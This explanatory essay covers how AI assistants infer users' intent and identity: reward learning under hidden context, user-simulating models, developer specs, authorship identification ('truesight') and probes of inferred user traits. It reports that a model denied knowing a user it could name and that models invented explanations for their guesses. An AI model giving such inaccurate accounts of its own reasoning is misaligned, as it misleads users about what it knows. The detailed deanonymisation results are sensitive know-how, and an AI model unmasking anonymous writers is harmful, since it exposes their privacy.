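Ouyang and colleagues warned that a labeller's idea of what the user intended might differ from what the user actually intended. Labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. These figures measure agreement among people reading the same prompt, so they can't show how often labellers misjudged the user's intent. For example, labellers could all agree that a cover letter needed proofreading when the user who sent it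 wanted something else.

The main results also rest on the judgements of labellers rather than customers. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with a prompt designed to make it follow instructions 71% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3. These are large improvements, and the team measured them on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

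The preferences carried over to other labellers. When the team trained reward models on four-fifths of the labellers and tested them on the rest, the models predicted 69.6% of the new labellers' choices, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they had trained on. InstructGPT had therefore learned how people doing this job tend to read a request, not just the tastes of 40 people. This is a population prior about users, learned indirectly from labellers.

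### When the judges want different things

Even when labellers agree on only 73% of comparisons, the reward model gives each reply a single score. Its inputs are the prompt and the reply, with no record of who judged them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes who the labeller is and what standard they applied. If users judge the replies, it also includes whatever they wanted but didn't write down.

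They proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any reply any score. The reason is fairly simple. Leaving aside a small term that keeps the scores from growing without limit, the loss is lowest when every reply a satisfies

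Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(people prefer a to b),

where both sums run over the other replies b. The left side is the number of comparisons the reward model expects a to win, and the right side is the number it actually wins on average. The left side increases with a's score, so replies that win more often get higher scores.

An invented example, not taken from the paper, shows how this can affect a user with a cover letter. Suppose that senders judge three replies to "make this better": a proofread letter (P), a rewritten one (R), and an offer of both (M). Sixty percent rank them P, M, R, and the other 40% rank them R, M, P. Each sender gives their favourite a value of 1, the offer of both 0.9, and their least favourite 0.

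| Reply | How often people prefer it to each alternative | Borda score | Mean value to senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, proofread | 60% over M, 60% over R | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| M, offer both | 40% over P, 60% over R | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| R, rewrite | 40% over P, 40% over M | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The Borda score is the sum of the two percentages. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead use an average that counts each option as tying with itself, which gives scores of 0.57, 0.50 and 0.43 and the same ranking. The reward model scores proofreading highest, so reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards proofreading every letter. As a result, 40% of senders get the reply they like least, although nearly everyone would have been happy with the offer of both.

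Replacing Borda count with a simple majority vote wouldn't change the result here, because proofreading wins both of its contests by 60 to 40. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a paper on voting theory and machine learning, points out a known flaw in Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head, but that flaw doesn't cause the problem in this case.

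A comparison records which reply someone prefers but not by how much. If everyone valued the offer of both at 0.1 instead of 0.9, they would rank the replies in the same order, but proofreading would then have the highest mean value. No method could distinguish these two cases using only the rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that any method that learns only from such comparisons will, for some populations, fail to order the options by mean value.

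In some populations, reward learning has been shown to rank options in the same order as their mean value. This happens if people's deviations from the mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, and the shape of that distribution meets a mild condition. These conditions might hold for two replies that differ slightly in clarity, but they fail for the cover letters, where people agree about M and sharply disagree about P and R.

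Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less often. This is slightly better for most users but much worse for those who need the money.

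A reward model can learn from hidden context when the prompt contains evidence of it. In an earlier invented example, two-thirds of people whose drafts had unfinished sentences wanted a rewrite. If two-thirds of this group rank the replies R, M, P and the rest rank them P, M, R, the scores for those drafts are 1.33 for R, 1.0 for M and 0.67 for P. A reward model can learn to favour rewriting for those drafts and proofreading for others, but it still has only one ranking for any given text.

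The example also assumes that the judges are the senders. If they are instead labellers who guess what most senders want, they might all rank proofreading first, and the data would contain no sign of the 40%. Or they might allow for either type of sender and rank the offer of both first, which would lead the reward model to favour it. The theorem takes the judgements as given, so it doesn't determine which of these happens.

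Real training also departs from the theorem's assumptions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a model can write a vast range of replies and changes while the developer collects data. For InstructGPT, most comparisons were between replies written by the fine-tuned models. If those models rarely offered both kinds of edit, labellers rarely had the chance to show that they liked being offered both.

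As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each reply a distribution of scores. They tested these on a dataset in which people had judged some replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without labels showing the reward model which standard had been used. In one version of the method, the text accounted for 53% of the variation in scores on the mixed data, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. So the method can detect that people are judging by different standards, but it doesn't identify which standard a particular user has.

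### Predicting the user's side of the conversation

The log loss on a conversation is the sum of the loss on the user's tokens and the loss on the assistant's tokens. A developer who fine-tunes a model on conversations can count only the loss on the assistant's tokens, a practice called loss masking. The model still processes the user's messages, but training changes how it does so only to the extent that this helps it predict the assistant's replies.

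Suppose a user asks an assistant to "make this better", the assistant rewrites her letter, and she answers, "I only wanted the typos fixed." Her answer is the best evidence in the conversation of what she meant. If her words count towards the loss, the model can reduce its loss by learning which drafts tend to come from people who will complain about a rewrite. If her words are masked, the complaint is only context for the assistant's next reply, and training doesn't penalise the model for failing to predict it. Masking also removes the incentive to learn things about users that affect what they write but not what the assistant should write, such as how they would phrase a follow-up.

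Masking removes an incentive but doesn't erase what the base model has already learned about writers. Developers can also keep some of the original training objective. Ouyang and colleagues mixed next-token training on collected text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, although they did this to keep its scores on standard language tests from falling, not to help it understand users.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained models to predict the user's turns instead of masking them. They had GPT-4o summarise what the user wanted in each of 384,336 ChatGPT conversations, leaving out the details. They then fine-tuned two small base models on most of these conversations to write the user's messages, given the summary and the conversation so far, and to predict when the user would leave. They called the resulting models user language models.

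They measured prediction by perplexity, which is e raised to the average log loss per token, so lower is better. On a separate collection of conversations, the larger user model had a perplexity of 14.92 without the summary of the user's intent and 7.42 with it. The summary therefore reduced the loss by log₂(14.92/7.42), or about 1 bit per token. On new conversations from the original collection, the reduction was about 0.4 bits per token.

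These savings give a rough idea of how much a user's intent affects their words, but they probably overstate it. GPT-4o wrote the summaries after reading the whole conversation, so they also reveal its topic. And because the model had trained with summaries, it may do worse than it should without one.

Results are mixed on whether training a model as an assistant makes it worse at predicting users. Without further training, the assistant version of the larger model predicted users' messages much better than the base version did, with a perplexity of 26.19 compared with 98.29 on the original collection without summaries, possibly because the base version was unfamiliar with the chat format. But when Naous and colleagues trained both versions to predict users, the base version became the better predictor. They suggest this is because base models learn from natural text, much of it written by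 people, whereas assistant training often uses synthetic text that is unlike what users write.

Assistants also imitate users poorly. Researchers often test assistants by having another assistant play the user, and Naous and colleagues found that these simulated users were too cooperative and too clear. On a measure of how much the vocabulary of opening messages varied, real users scored 94%, the larger user model 95%, and GPT-4o playing a user 74%. The team also reports that better assistants were worse at playing users.

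Simulated users who explain everything leave assistants little to infer, which makes it harder to measure how well assistants infer intent. On coding and maths problems, GPT-4o succeeded 74.6% of the time when an assistant model played the user, but only 57.4% of the time when the user language model did. Naous and colleagues attribute the fall to more realistic users, who rephrase things and reveal their needs gradually. Some of the fall could also occur because the simulator is a small model that sometimes conveys the problem badly.

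An assistant has to infer a user's intent from a message. By Bayes' rule, this requires the population prior over intents and an estimate of how likely people with each intent are to send that message. A user language model generates a message from an intent, so it could in principle supply that estimate, although Naous and colleagues built theirs to simulate users.

### The developers' written rules

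Developers now also publish documents explaining how their assistants should interpret requests. These documents describe intended behavior, and both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that their models don't always follow them. Guo and Wolfe released a set of tests for how closely models follow OpenAI's document (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*, March 2026).

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the assistant to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, using cues in the conversation, background knowledge and any user history. Some messages contain no instruction. Someone who pastes in an error message probably wants an explanation, and someone who pastes in code with failing tests probably wants a fix. If the intent is unclear, the assistant should give a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. It should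 be more cautious when taking actions that would be hard to undo.

OpenAI also tells the assistant to assume that a user it knows nothing about has goals and preferences "similar to an average, reasonable human being". This rule is an explicit population prior, intended partly to keep the assistant from asking trivial questions, and evidence about the particular user can override it. OpenAI limits how far the assistant can act on its inferences. For example, the assistant can suggest ways to handle a dispute with a colleague, but it must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

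One of OpenAI's examples accounts for less typical users as well as the average one. Someone asks whether the tooth fairy is real, with no other context. Most people who can type the question presumably know the answer, but a parent might be asking with a child listening, so OpenAI's preferred reply is that some people believe in her and some don't. A plain "no" would suit most senders but could spoil the story for a child in a few cases. The preferred reply is a little less direct for everyone but works in both situations, like the offer of both edits in the cover letter example.

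These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record updates in December 2025 and August 2026, but the changes they describe are minor edits or concern other subjects, such as teenage users and questions with false premises.

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and uses it both to train its Claude models and to explain them to the public. The document separates several things a user may want, three of which are close to distinctions made earlier. Immediate desires are what the person wants from this exchange. Final goals are the reasons behind the request. A user who asks an assistant to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so the assistant should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. Background desiderata are standards the person might never think to mention, such as staying in the same programming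 language.

Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". If a user asks for a word that means happy, offering only one would be too literal, because the user may want several to choose from. Substantial edits would be too liberal a response to a request to improve an essay's flow, since the user probably doesn't want the content changed. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

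The essay example is close to the cover letters, and it supports the man who wanted proofreading. But "flow" indicates what kind of improvement the user wants, unlike "better". An assistant following Anthropic's rules would have to decide whether "make this better" is unclear enough to justify a question, while one following OpenAI's would have to decide whether the question is trivial. If the assistant judges wrongly, the woman who wanted a rewrite may get a few corrected commas, or the man who wanted proofreading may have to answer a question he thinks is obvious.

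## Recognising the writer of a short text, from 2023

Users rarely tell an assistant who they are, but it may be able to infer this from their writing. Stropkay and colleagues could attribute whole books to the right novelist by training a separate model on each novelist's work. A prompt is much shorter than a book, and an assistant is a single general model. From 2023, researchers tested whether such a model could name a writer, or infer the writer's traits, from a few hundred words.

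### The first demonstrations

After writing *Simulators*, janus tested whether the base model of GPT-4 could recognise the writer of a short text. janus gave it two comments on the same LessWrong forum post, one by the pseudonymous blogger Gwern and one by the researcher Beth Barnes, and measured the probability it assigned to various names as the author of each. For Gwern's comment, which was 300 words long according to *Language Models Model Us* (2024), the model assigned his name a probability of about 92%. For Barnes's comment, it assigned her name about 6%, and janus listed three other names that ranked higher.

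The gap between 92% and 6% largely reflects how probable the model considered each name to begin with. As a baseline, janus measured each name's probability after the other person's comment. Barnes's name rose from 0.005% at baseline to 5.9% after her own comment, a 1,098-fold increase. The main spelling of Gwern's rose from 2.4% to about 85%, a 35-fold increase, and couldn't have risen more than 42-fold because a probability can't exceed 1. By Bayes' rule, evidence as strong as Barnes's comment would have raised a name that started at 2.4% to about 97%. Gwern's name started much higher than hers, and a reply to janus pointed out that he had written more than 11,000 comments on the forum.

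Members of the forum call this ability truesight. The essay *Truesight* defines it as inferring from a text alone the properties of whatever produced it, especially the author and the circumstances of writing. A property counts only if the text doesn't state it and the model predicts it better than chance. Truesight in this sense is a form of writer inference that covers traits as well as names.

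A weaker base model with the same training cutoff gave Gwern's name about 1/66 of the probability that GPT-4's base model did, and Barnes's name about 1/576. janus concluded that truesight was improving quickly as models grew. Results with assistant models depended more on the wording of the question. One forum member who replied to janus got ChatGPT to name Gwern only on the third prompt, while another got his name from the public GPT-4 in all ten tries. Gwern repeated the test on GPT-4's base model with a new comment of his own, and it named him easily.

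None of this gives an accuracy rate, and few people write as much online as Gwern. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) had several models infer personal attributes, rather than names, from Reddit posts. According to *Language Models Model Us*, they compared the answers with what human investigators could discover. Larger models did consistently better. Because the investigators' findings served as the answer key, a model that made the same mistake as the investigators would get credit for it.

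*Language Models Model Us* avoided this problem by using what the writers had said about themselves. Its texts were essays from OKCupid dating profiles written in 2012. In most runs, GPT-3.5 received essays by 300 people, averaging about 300 words each, and chose between fixed answers, such as male or female. The baseline ignored the essays and used only how common each answer was in the population.

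The table includes Brier scores, which measure how good the stated probabilities were. Each possible answer has a value of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and the score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the stated probabilities. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Answering "50% male, 50% female" every time scores 0.5.

| Trait | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Baseline Brier score | GPT-3.5 Brier score |
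|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| College education | 55.6% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Age (up to 30, or older) | 53.2% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 |

The model did much better than the baseline on gender, education and ethnicity. On age it chose the right answer more often, but it gave its wrong answers such high probabilities that its Brier score was slightly worse. On sexual orientation it did far worse than the baseline, apparently because it gave too much weight to cues in the essays and too little to the population prior. That mistake is easy to make when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

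Dating profiles are also unusually informative, because people write them to describe themselves. When the researchers removed profiles containing words that gave away the writer's gender, accuracy on gender fell only from 90% to 88%. They didn't screen for the other traits, and one of their sample profiles mentions moving to California after finishing college. A better test used school essays that were written on set topics and were too recent to be in the model's training data. Accuracy on gender was still 80%.

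### Journalists and bloggers test Claude

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could name her from unpublished writing. Her shortest passage, the start of a column about a foreign political television series, was 125 words long according to her article and SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words of unpublished* (2026), though her article's subtitle mentions 150. ChatGPT attributed the passage to Matthew Yglesias and Google's Gemini to Scott Alexander, two other writers with large online followings.

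A political column is close to what Piper usually publishes, so she tried other kinds of writing. Claude also named her from a report on a pupil's progress, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel, and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. ChatGPT recognised her from the review and the essay. Piper suspected that the essay helped the models somewhat, since it was about competitive debating, which she had done.

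An assistant may have information about the user besides the text, such as saved preferences. Piper turned off the memory feature and used a private chat, and she got the same result from a friend's computer and through Anthropic's programming interface. When one of her readers tried the test, Claude kept attributing the passage to writers listed in his preferences, and it named Piper only after he deleted the list. Another reader's suggestion is harder to rule out. Piper gives every new model this test, so a model might have learned from its training data that she is a good guess whenever someone asks who wrote a passage.

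The tests failed on friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names. Given one friend's messages from a private group chat, Claude guessed two other members of the chat, one of them Piper. It attributed another friend's writing to a third friend. Piper thinks people pick up habits of style from those around them. If so, the model had recognised the writer's social circle but not the writer. Knowing the circle may be nearly as useful as knowing the name for predicting text or guessing what someone would like.

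Piper also asked the models how they had reached their answers, and found many of the explanations absurd. Claude supported one correct answer by claiming that effective altruists are known for loving the film, which she doubts. She concluded that the models make up their reasons afterwards. A model can therefore use evidence in a text without being able to describe that evidence accurately.

Other writers got similar results. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the journalist Megan McArdle, whom Opus 4.7 named from 1,441 words of an unfinished romance novel and 1,132 words of a science fiction novel. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) reports that it also named him, although he considers himself a very minor figure online. When he asked Claude directly, it answered that it did not know who he was. In the forum discussion of the post, a reader said that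 Claude recognised the text only when he told it that the writer was British.

These writers all chose their own samples, and people whom Claude failed to recognise had less reason to write about it. Their reports show that Claude can recognise a writer from as few as 125 words, but not how often it does.

### Anonymous reviewers and Reddit users

The largest test so far is in a November 2026 preprint, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models 18,677 texts by people and asked for each writer's name. The models had no web search, list of candidates or other writing samples, so they could use only the text and what they had learned in training.

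Most of the texts, 15,136 of them, were confidential reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Hal Daumé III, a member of the team who had helped run the conference, had ethics approval to study the reviews and ran these experiments himself, so his colleagues never saw the texts. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that month, named the right reviewer 55.4% of the time. This counts names with an abbreviated first name or a missing middle name as correct, and requiring an exact match lowers the figure to 50.1%. Guessing at random, even from the full list of 3,342 reviewers, would be right about 0.03% of the time.

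The team also collected writing published after 22 September 2026, too recent for most of the models to have seen. The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the writer or, for research papers, any one of the writers.

| Texts | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,136 ICML 2020 reviews | 55.4 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
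| 398 private reviews by six volunteers | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| 120 research papers on language processing | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| 206 stories and novel excerpts | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,258 Reddit comments | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 1,559 published reviews from journals | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

Fable 5.2 was best on every kind of text, and it named nearly twice as many Reddit users as Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier. DeepSeek, the only open-weight model tested, did poorly throughout.

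The low scores on journal reviews are largely due to AI-written text. A commercial detector, made by a company that employs one of the team, labelled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-written. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of those, compared with 39.3% of the rest. Similarly, if an assistant drafted one of the cover letters discussed earlier, the text may contain little evidence about the sender.

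Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 more often recognised Reddit users who had posted more in the same community over a year. It named the user for 69% of the 165 comments by people with more than 500 posts and comments there, 13% of those by people with between 1 and 50, and 2% of those by people with none. Because active users also contributed more comments to the sample, giving each user equal weight lowered the average from 31% to 24%.

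Fable 5.2's stated confidence was also a fairly good guide to whether it was right. On the recently published texts, it gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. Only 0.3% of all its answers were both wrong and given with a confidence of 80% or more. DeepSeek's stated confidence averaged 43%, but it was right only about 5% of the time.

All of these texts were longer than a typical short request. The Reddit comments had at least 200 words each. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 13.8% of the stories under 500 words and 43.3% of those over 4,000, though the longer stories may also have had better-known authors. The study didn't test anything as short as "make this better", where nearly all the evidence about the sender would have to come from the attached draft.

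Another 2026 paper, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* by Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, used web search and pools of candidates to match users across platforms, according to Desai and colleagues. A system can do this by finding and comparing two sets of posts, even if the model learned nothing about the person in training. Its success therefore depends on what the system can look up, and is weaker evidence about what a model infers from a single message.

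### Exposure and reasoning effort

The results for active Reddit users suggest that recognition depends on how much of a person's writing the model saw in training. Outsiders can't check this directly, because the developers don't publish their training data. Desai and colleagues instead gave the models people's names or usernames, without any text, and asked them to rate each one's familiarity from 0 to 3.

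The models' familiarity ratings predicted well whether they could identify a writer. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it had rated 0, and was right on 76% of reviews by those it had rated 3. When one Reddit account that Opus 5.5 could identify was paired with one that it couldn't, Opus had given the identifiable account the higher rating about 89% of the time, counting ties as half. Ranking the accounts by number of recent posts instead gave 78%.

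A model can rate a name as unfamiliar, or recall nothing about it, and still produce that name when it reads the person's writing. In a sample of 565 Reddit accounts, Opus 5.5 identified 197 from their comments, including 31 it had rated as unfamiliar. The same may have been true of Stevens when Claude said it didn't know him.

Reasoning for longer before answering also helps a model recognise writers, mostly those it rates as slightly familiar. The team varied the reasoning setting on 442 Reddit comments from 216 accounts. For accounts that Fable 5.2 had rated very familiar, it was right about 90% of the time at every setting. For 19 accounts that it had rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8.4% at the lowest setting to 44.2% at the highest. For unfamiliar accounts, accuracy stayed at zero until the highest setting, where it reached about 8%. Desai and colleagues compare this to recalling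 obscure facts, which also improves when a model reasons for longer. Longer reasoning can help only if the model retained some information about the person from its training data.

### Separating style from topic and memory

A model can name a writer correctly without recognising their style, because the text may mention the writer's employer or cover a subject that only a few people work on. The essay *Truesight* proposes a benchmark, TruesightBench, designed to separate recognising style from using clues like these, but its author hasn't built it. The benchmark would ask models to infer a writer's traits or pick the writer from a list of candidates, and would exclude the open-ended naming that Piper and Desai's team tested.

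The proposal includes several altered versions of each text. One hides the names of people, places and organisations, another standardises punctuation and capital letters, and a third is a paraphrase written by a model. If a model stays accurate after a change, it wasn't relying only on what the change removed. The benchmark would also compare models with people, simple statistical measures of style, and a program that always gives the most common answer. An assistant may decline to speculate about a user, so the benchmark would require it to choose from fixed options, or would measure the probability of each option directly.

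In several tests of this kind, Desai and colleagues removed writers' names from the texts but left in references to earlier work, which can reveal who a reviewer is. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the journal reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of the others. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation, so self-citation explains only a minority of the successes.

To test the effect of topic, the team used 34 recent papers that the detector had labelled as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 only five keywords for each paper and asked which researchers worked on that problem. Its two suggestions included one of the writers for 12% of the papers. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. Given the full text and asked who wrote it, Opus was right for 76%. Topic alone is therefore a good guide when described in a paragraph, but not in five keywords. The further rise to 76% can't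 be due entirely to style, because a full paper also contains more details of the research and more references.

Rewriting the texts provides better evidence about style. The team had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the writer while keeping the meaning, then asked Opus 5.5 and Argon to name the writers again. On the volunteers' private reviews, accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15% for both models. On research papers, Opus's accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%. Style seems to have mattered a great deal for the reviews and very little for the papers, where the content was enough. But the rewriting may also have blurred some telling details, so the fall for reviews may overstate the role of style.

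The models' explanations are less useful for this purpose, even when they are accurate, because a model can give a true fact about a reviewer that had nothing to do with how it arrived at the name. In the ICML experiment, Argon used web searches to check 5,414 factual claims in four models' explanations and found support for 95.9% of them, a much higher share than Piper's examples would suggest.

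A model might name the writer of a text because it saw that text in training with the name attached. The ICML reviews rule this out, because the conference never published them. Every correct name in these studies still depended on some memory of the writer, usually from their published work, because a model can't name someone it has never encountered. TruesightBench would recruit writers whose work had never been in any training data, and test what a model could infer about them. Of the experiments here, the one on school essays in *Language Models Model Us* comes closest to this, but it tested only whether models could infer the writers' traits.

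### From a name to an intent

For an assistant, recognising the writer is useful only if it helps predict what the writer wants. The relation has the same form as the earlier sum over writers:

p(intent | text) = Σ p(writer | text) × p(intent | writer, text).

The naming experiments measure the first factor. For a well-known writer and a long enough text, a good model can put nearly all of the probability on the right person. This is direct evidence that text carries information about who wrote it, and that models trained on text learn to extract it. But the second factor depends on what the model has learned about that person's requests, and published writing contains few of those. If Claude recognised Piper from a draft column sent with "make this better", it could match its edits to her usual prose, but it would still have to guess whether she wanted a rewrite or proofreading.

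Identifying one reviewer out of 3,342 takes log₂ 3,342, or about 11.7 bits of information. Choosing between a rewrite and proofreading takes at most 1 bit, but a text that identifies its writer can still contain no information about that choice.

Desai and colleagues tested whether a model could use what it had learned about a writer, though to imitate the writer rather than to help them. They gave Opus 5.5 a Reddit username and a community, and had it write two comments in that person's style. They then showed it the comments and asked who had written them. It named the person it had imitated at least once for 45% of the 166 accounts that it found familiar and had identified from real comments, and for none of the 149 that it neither found familiar nor had identified. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so people who knew the writers may have found them less convincing. The results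 do suggest that what a model has learned about someone can affect what it writes as well as whom it names. However, how someone writes on a forum is only indirect evidence of what they want from an assistant.

Most users haven't published enough for a model to recognise their writing. Opus 5.5 didn't name the writer of any of the 71 stories by people without a profile on the book site Goodreads, and even Fable 5.2 named the writers of only 4%. For such users, an assistant has to rely on their traits and the groups they belong to, as GPT-3.5 did with the dating profiles.

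## What models internally record about their users, from 2024

An assistant may hold information about a user that never appears in its replies. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open assistant model, during a conversation. They wanted people to see how a reply might depend on what the model had inferred about them, which asking the model doesn't reliably reveal.

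To get labelled examples, Chen and colleagues had a language model write conversations in which it played users with particular traits. They trained one set of probes on the model's activations at the end of an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", added to each conversation. These probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, according to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a paper on how to judge such scores. The team trained a separate set, which they used for steering, on activations from the end of the user's message. Those probes were right 91% to 96% of the time.

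Chen and colleagues steered the model at several layers, using a probe's weights for a chosen group, scaled by a factor N, as the direction. The answers changed with the trait. If the model treats a user as poor, for instance, it may leave more expensive flights out of its travel advice. They also found that the model gave longer and more detailed replies to users it took to be men than to those it took to be women.

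### The user or the user's words

In a talk, Viegas (2024), a member of the team, questioned how to interpret these results. Given the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe for socioeconomic status classifies the user as wealthy. The model may have inferred something about the person, or its activations may just reflect a word associated with wealth. These explanations would lead to different classifications of someone who writes "I wash Rolls-Royces for a living", which contains the word but doesn't suggest that the user is wealthy.

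*How High Is 0.6?* tested whether the four traits could be identified from wording alone. It trained a classifier on the same conversations using only counts of words, word pairs and short character strings, without a language model. From the user's messages alone, the classifier identified the traits with accuracies of 91% to 98%. The paper also measured what probes added to this baseline, with a negative score meaning that a probe did worse. The probes that followed the unfinished sentence scored 0.27 for gender, 0.14 for status, 0.11 for age and −0.24 for education, while every steering probe scored below zero.

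So the published accuracies can't establish that the model has a user model, but as the paper points out, they don't rule one out either, because a model that had inferred the user's status perfectly would get the same high score. Testing this would require conversations in which the wording doesn't give the trait away. The model that played the users seems to have written them as stereotypes, and real people's wording gives away their traits less readily.

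### Changing one feature at a time

A forum post from August 2026 tested which details of a message change the probes' readings. Its author wrote 48 neutral messages on everyday subjects such as cooking, travel and tech support, then edited one feature of each at a time to make 520 pairs. The main model was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. The probes replicated those of Chen and colleagues, with one added for mood. The author reports that the readings form after a single message.

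| Edit | Trait | How often the reading flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Adding one emoji | Gender | 15% of relevant pairs, always from male to female |
| Adding one emoji | Status | 25% |
| Adding a luxury word, such as "five-star" | Status | 6 of 10 pairs |
| Adding a budget word, such as "cheapest" | Status | 1 of 16 pairs |
| Adding typos | Education | 8%, downward with one exception |
| Using only lower case or dropping punctuation | Education | 7%, downward |

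More complex grammar raised the education reading, while British spelling and spelled-out contractions had almost no effect on any reading. Moving the emoji from the end of the message to the middle preserved 89% of its effect, so the probes were probably not just reacting to the last thing in the text.

The author then trained new probes on three larger open models from the Gemma, Llama and OLMo families and reran all the pairs. The effects ranked in much the same order as in the original model (correlations of 0.88 to 0.92), although the standardised effect of an emoji on gender was less than half as large in two of the three. The models may agree because they learned the same associations from human writing. But if the probes for all four models were trained on the same artificial conversations, the agreement may instead reflect patterns in the writing of whichever model generated those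 conversations.

Unlike a plain accuracy score, pairs like these show that the edit caused the change in the reading, because nothing else differs between the two messages. But they can't show whether the reading is about the user, and the mood probe responded partly to the conversation's overall emotional tone.

### The male default

The emoji flips all went one way because the gender probe, which gave "male" a probability of 0.94 for a neutral question, produced hardly any female readings that could flip. The table shows the probe's readings for several phrases as probabilities and as log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which pieces of evidence can be added together.

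| Message | Probability of male | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 0.94 | 2.75 |
| "My wife and I" | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| "My husband and I" | 0.97 | 3.5 |
| "As a dad of three" | 0.996 | 5.5 |
| "As a mum of three" | about 0.5 | 0 |

"Dad" and "mum" move the reading by the same amount, 2.75, in opposite directions. Because the default reading is male, "dad" makes a male reading nearly certain, while "mum" only brings the odds back to about even. In terms of Bayes' rule, the neutral question has prior odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of male, and "mum of three" divides those odds by 16. With an even prior, the same evidence would have made the user 94% likely to be female.

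A strong prior is only part of the trouble, because the probe also treated "mum of three" as weak evidence when it is strong. Very few men describe themselves that way. If one in 1,000 people who write the phrase is a man, the log odds that the writer is male should end near −7, whatever the reading was before. An emoji had an even smaller effect. It moved the log odds by 0.62 on average, which would take a neutral message only from a probability of 0.94 to about 0.89. The messages that flipped must have started closer to the boundary or moved much further than average.

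The reading for "my husband and I" moved towards male, which is odder. One reader of the post suggested that any explicitly male word might push the probe that way, which is the same worry Viegas had. The author doubted that the difference between 0.94 and 0.97 would replicate, because each figure came from a single phrase.

The default may also come more from the probe than from the model. The constant b in a probe's score comes from its training examples, which were full of cues about gender. A neutral message has few such cues, so the constant can determine the probe's answer. But the author says Chen and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their model, even with longer conversations.

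### Stereotypes against stated identity

The conversations by Chen and colleagues conveyed users' traits mostly through stereotypes, so they couldn't show how a model would treat a stereotype on its own. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) varied stated traits and stereotypes separately. They built 14,000 conversations from templates, covering 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or socioeconomic status. The user began by either stating a trait ("I am a 16-year-old") or just saying hello, then asked six rounds of questions about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The questions mentioned either neutral items, such as bread, or items that published research associates with a group, such as miso soup with Asian people and beer with men.

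The team tested versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the same three model families as the forum post. They trained their probes only on the opening messages, so the training data didn't include the stereotypes, and they gave the probes a "no information" option. They also measured which group's name the model gave the highest probability as an ending to "I think the race of this user is", which doesn't require a probe.

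When users stated a trait and then moved on to neutral topics, the models mostly retained it. Llama's probes stayed above 90% accuracy to the end of the conversation, but the accuracy of OLMo's age probe fell to 67%.

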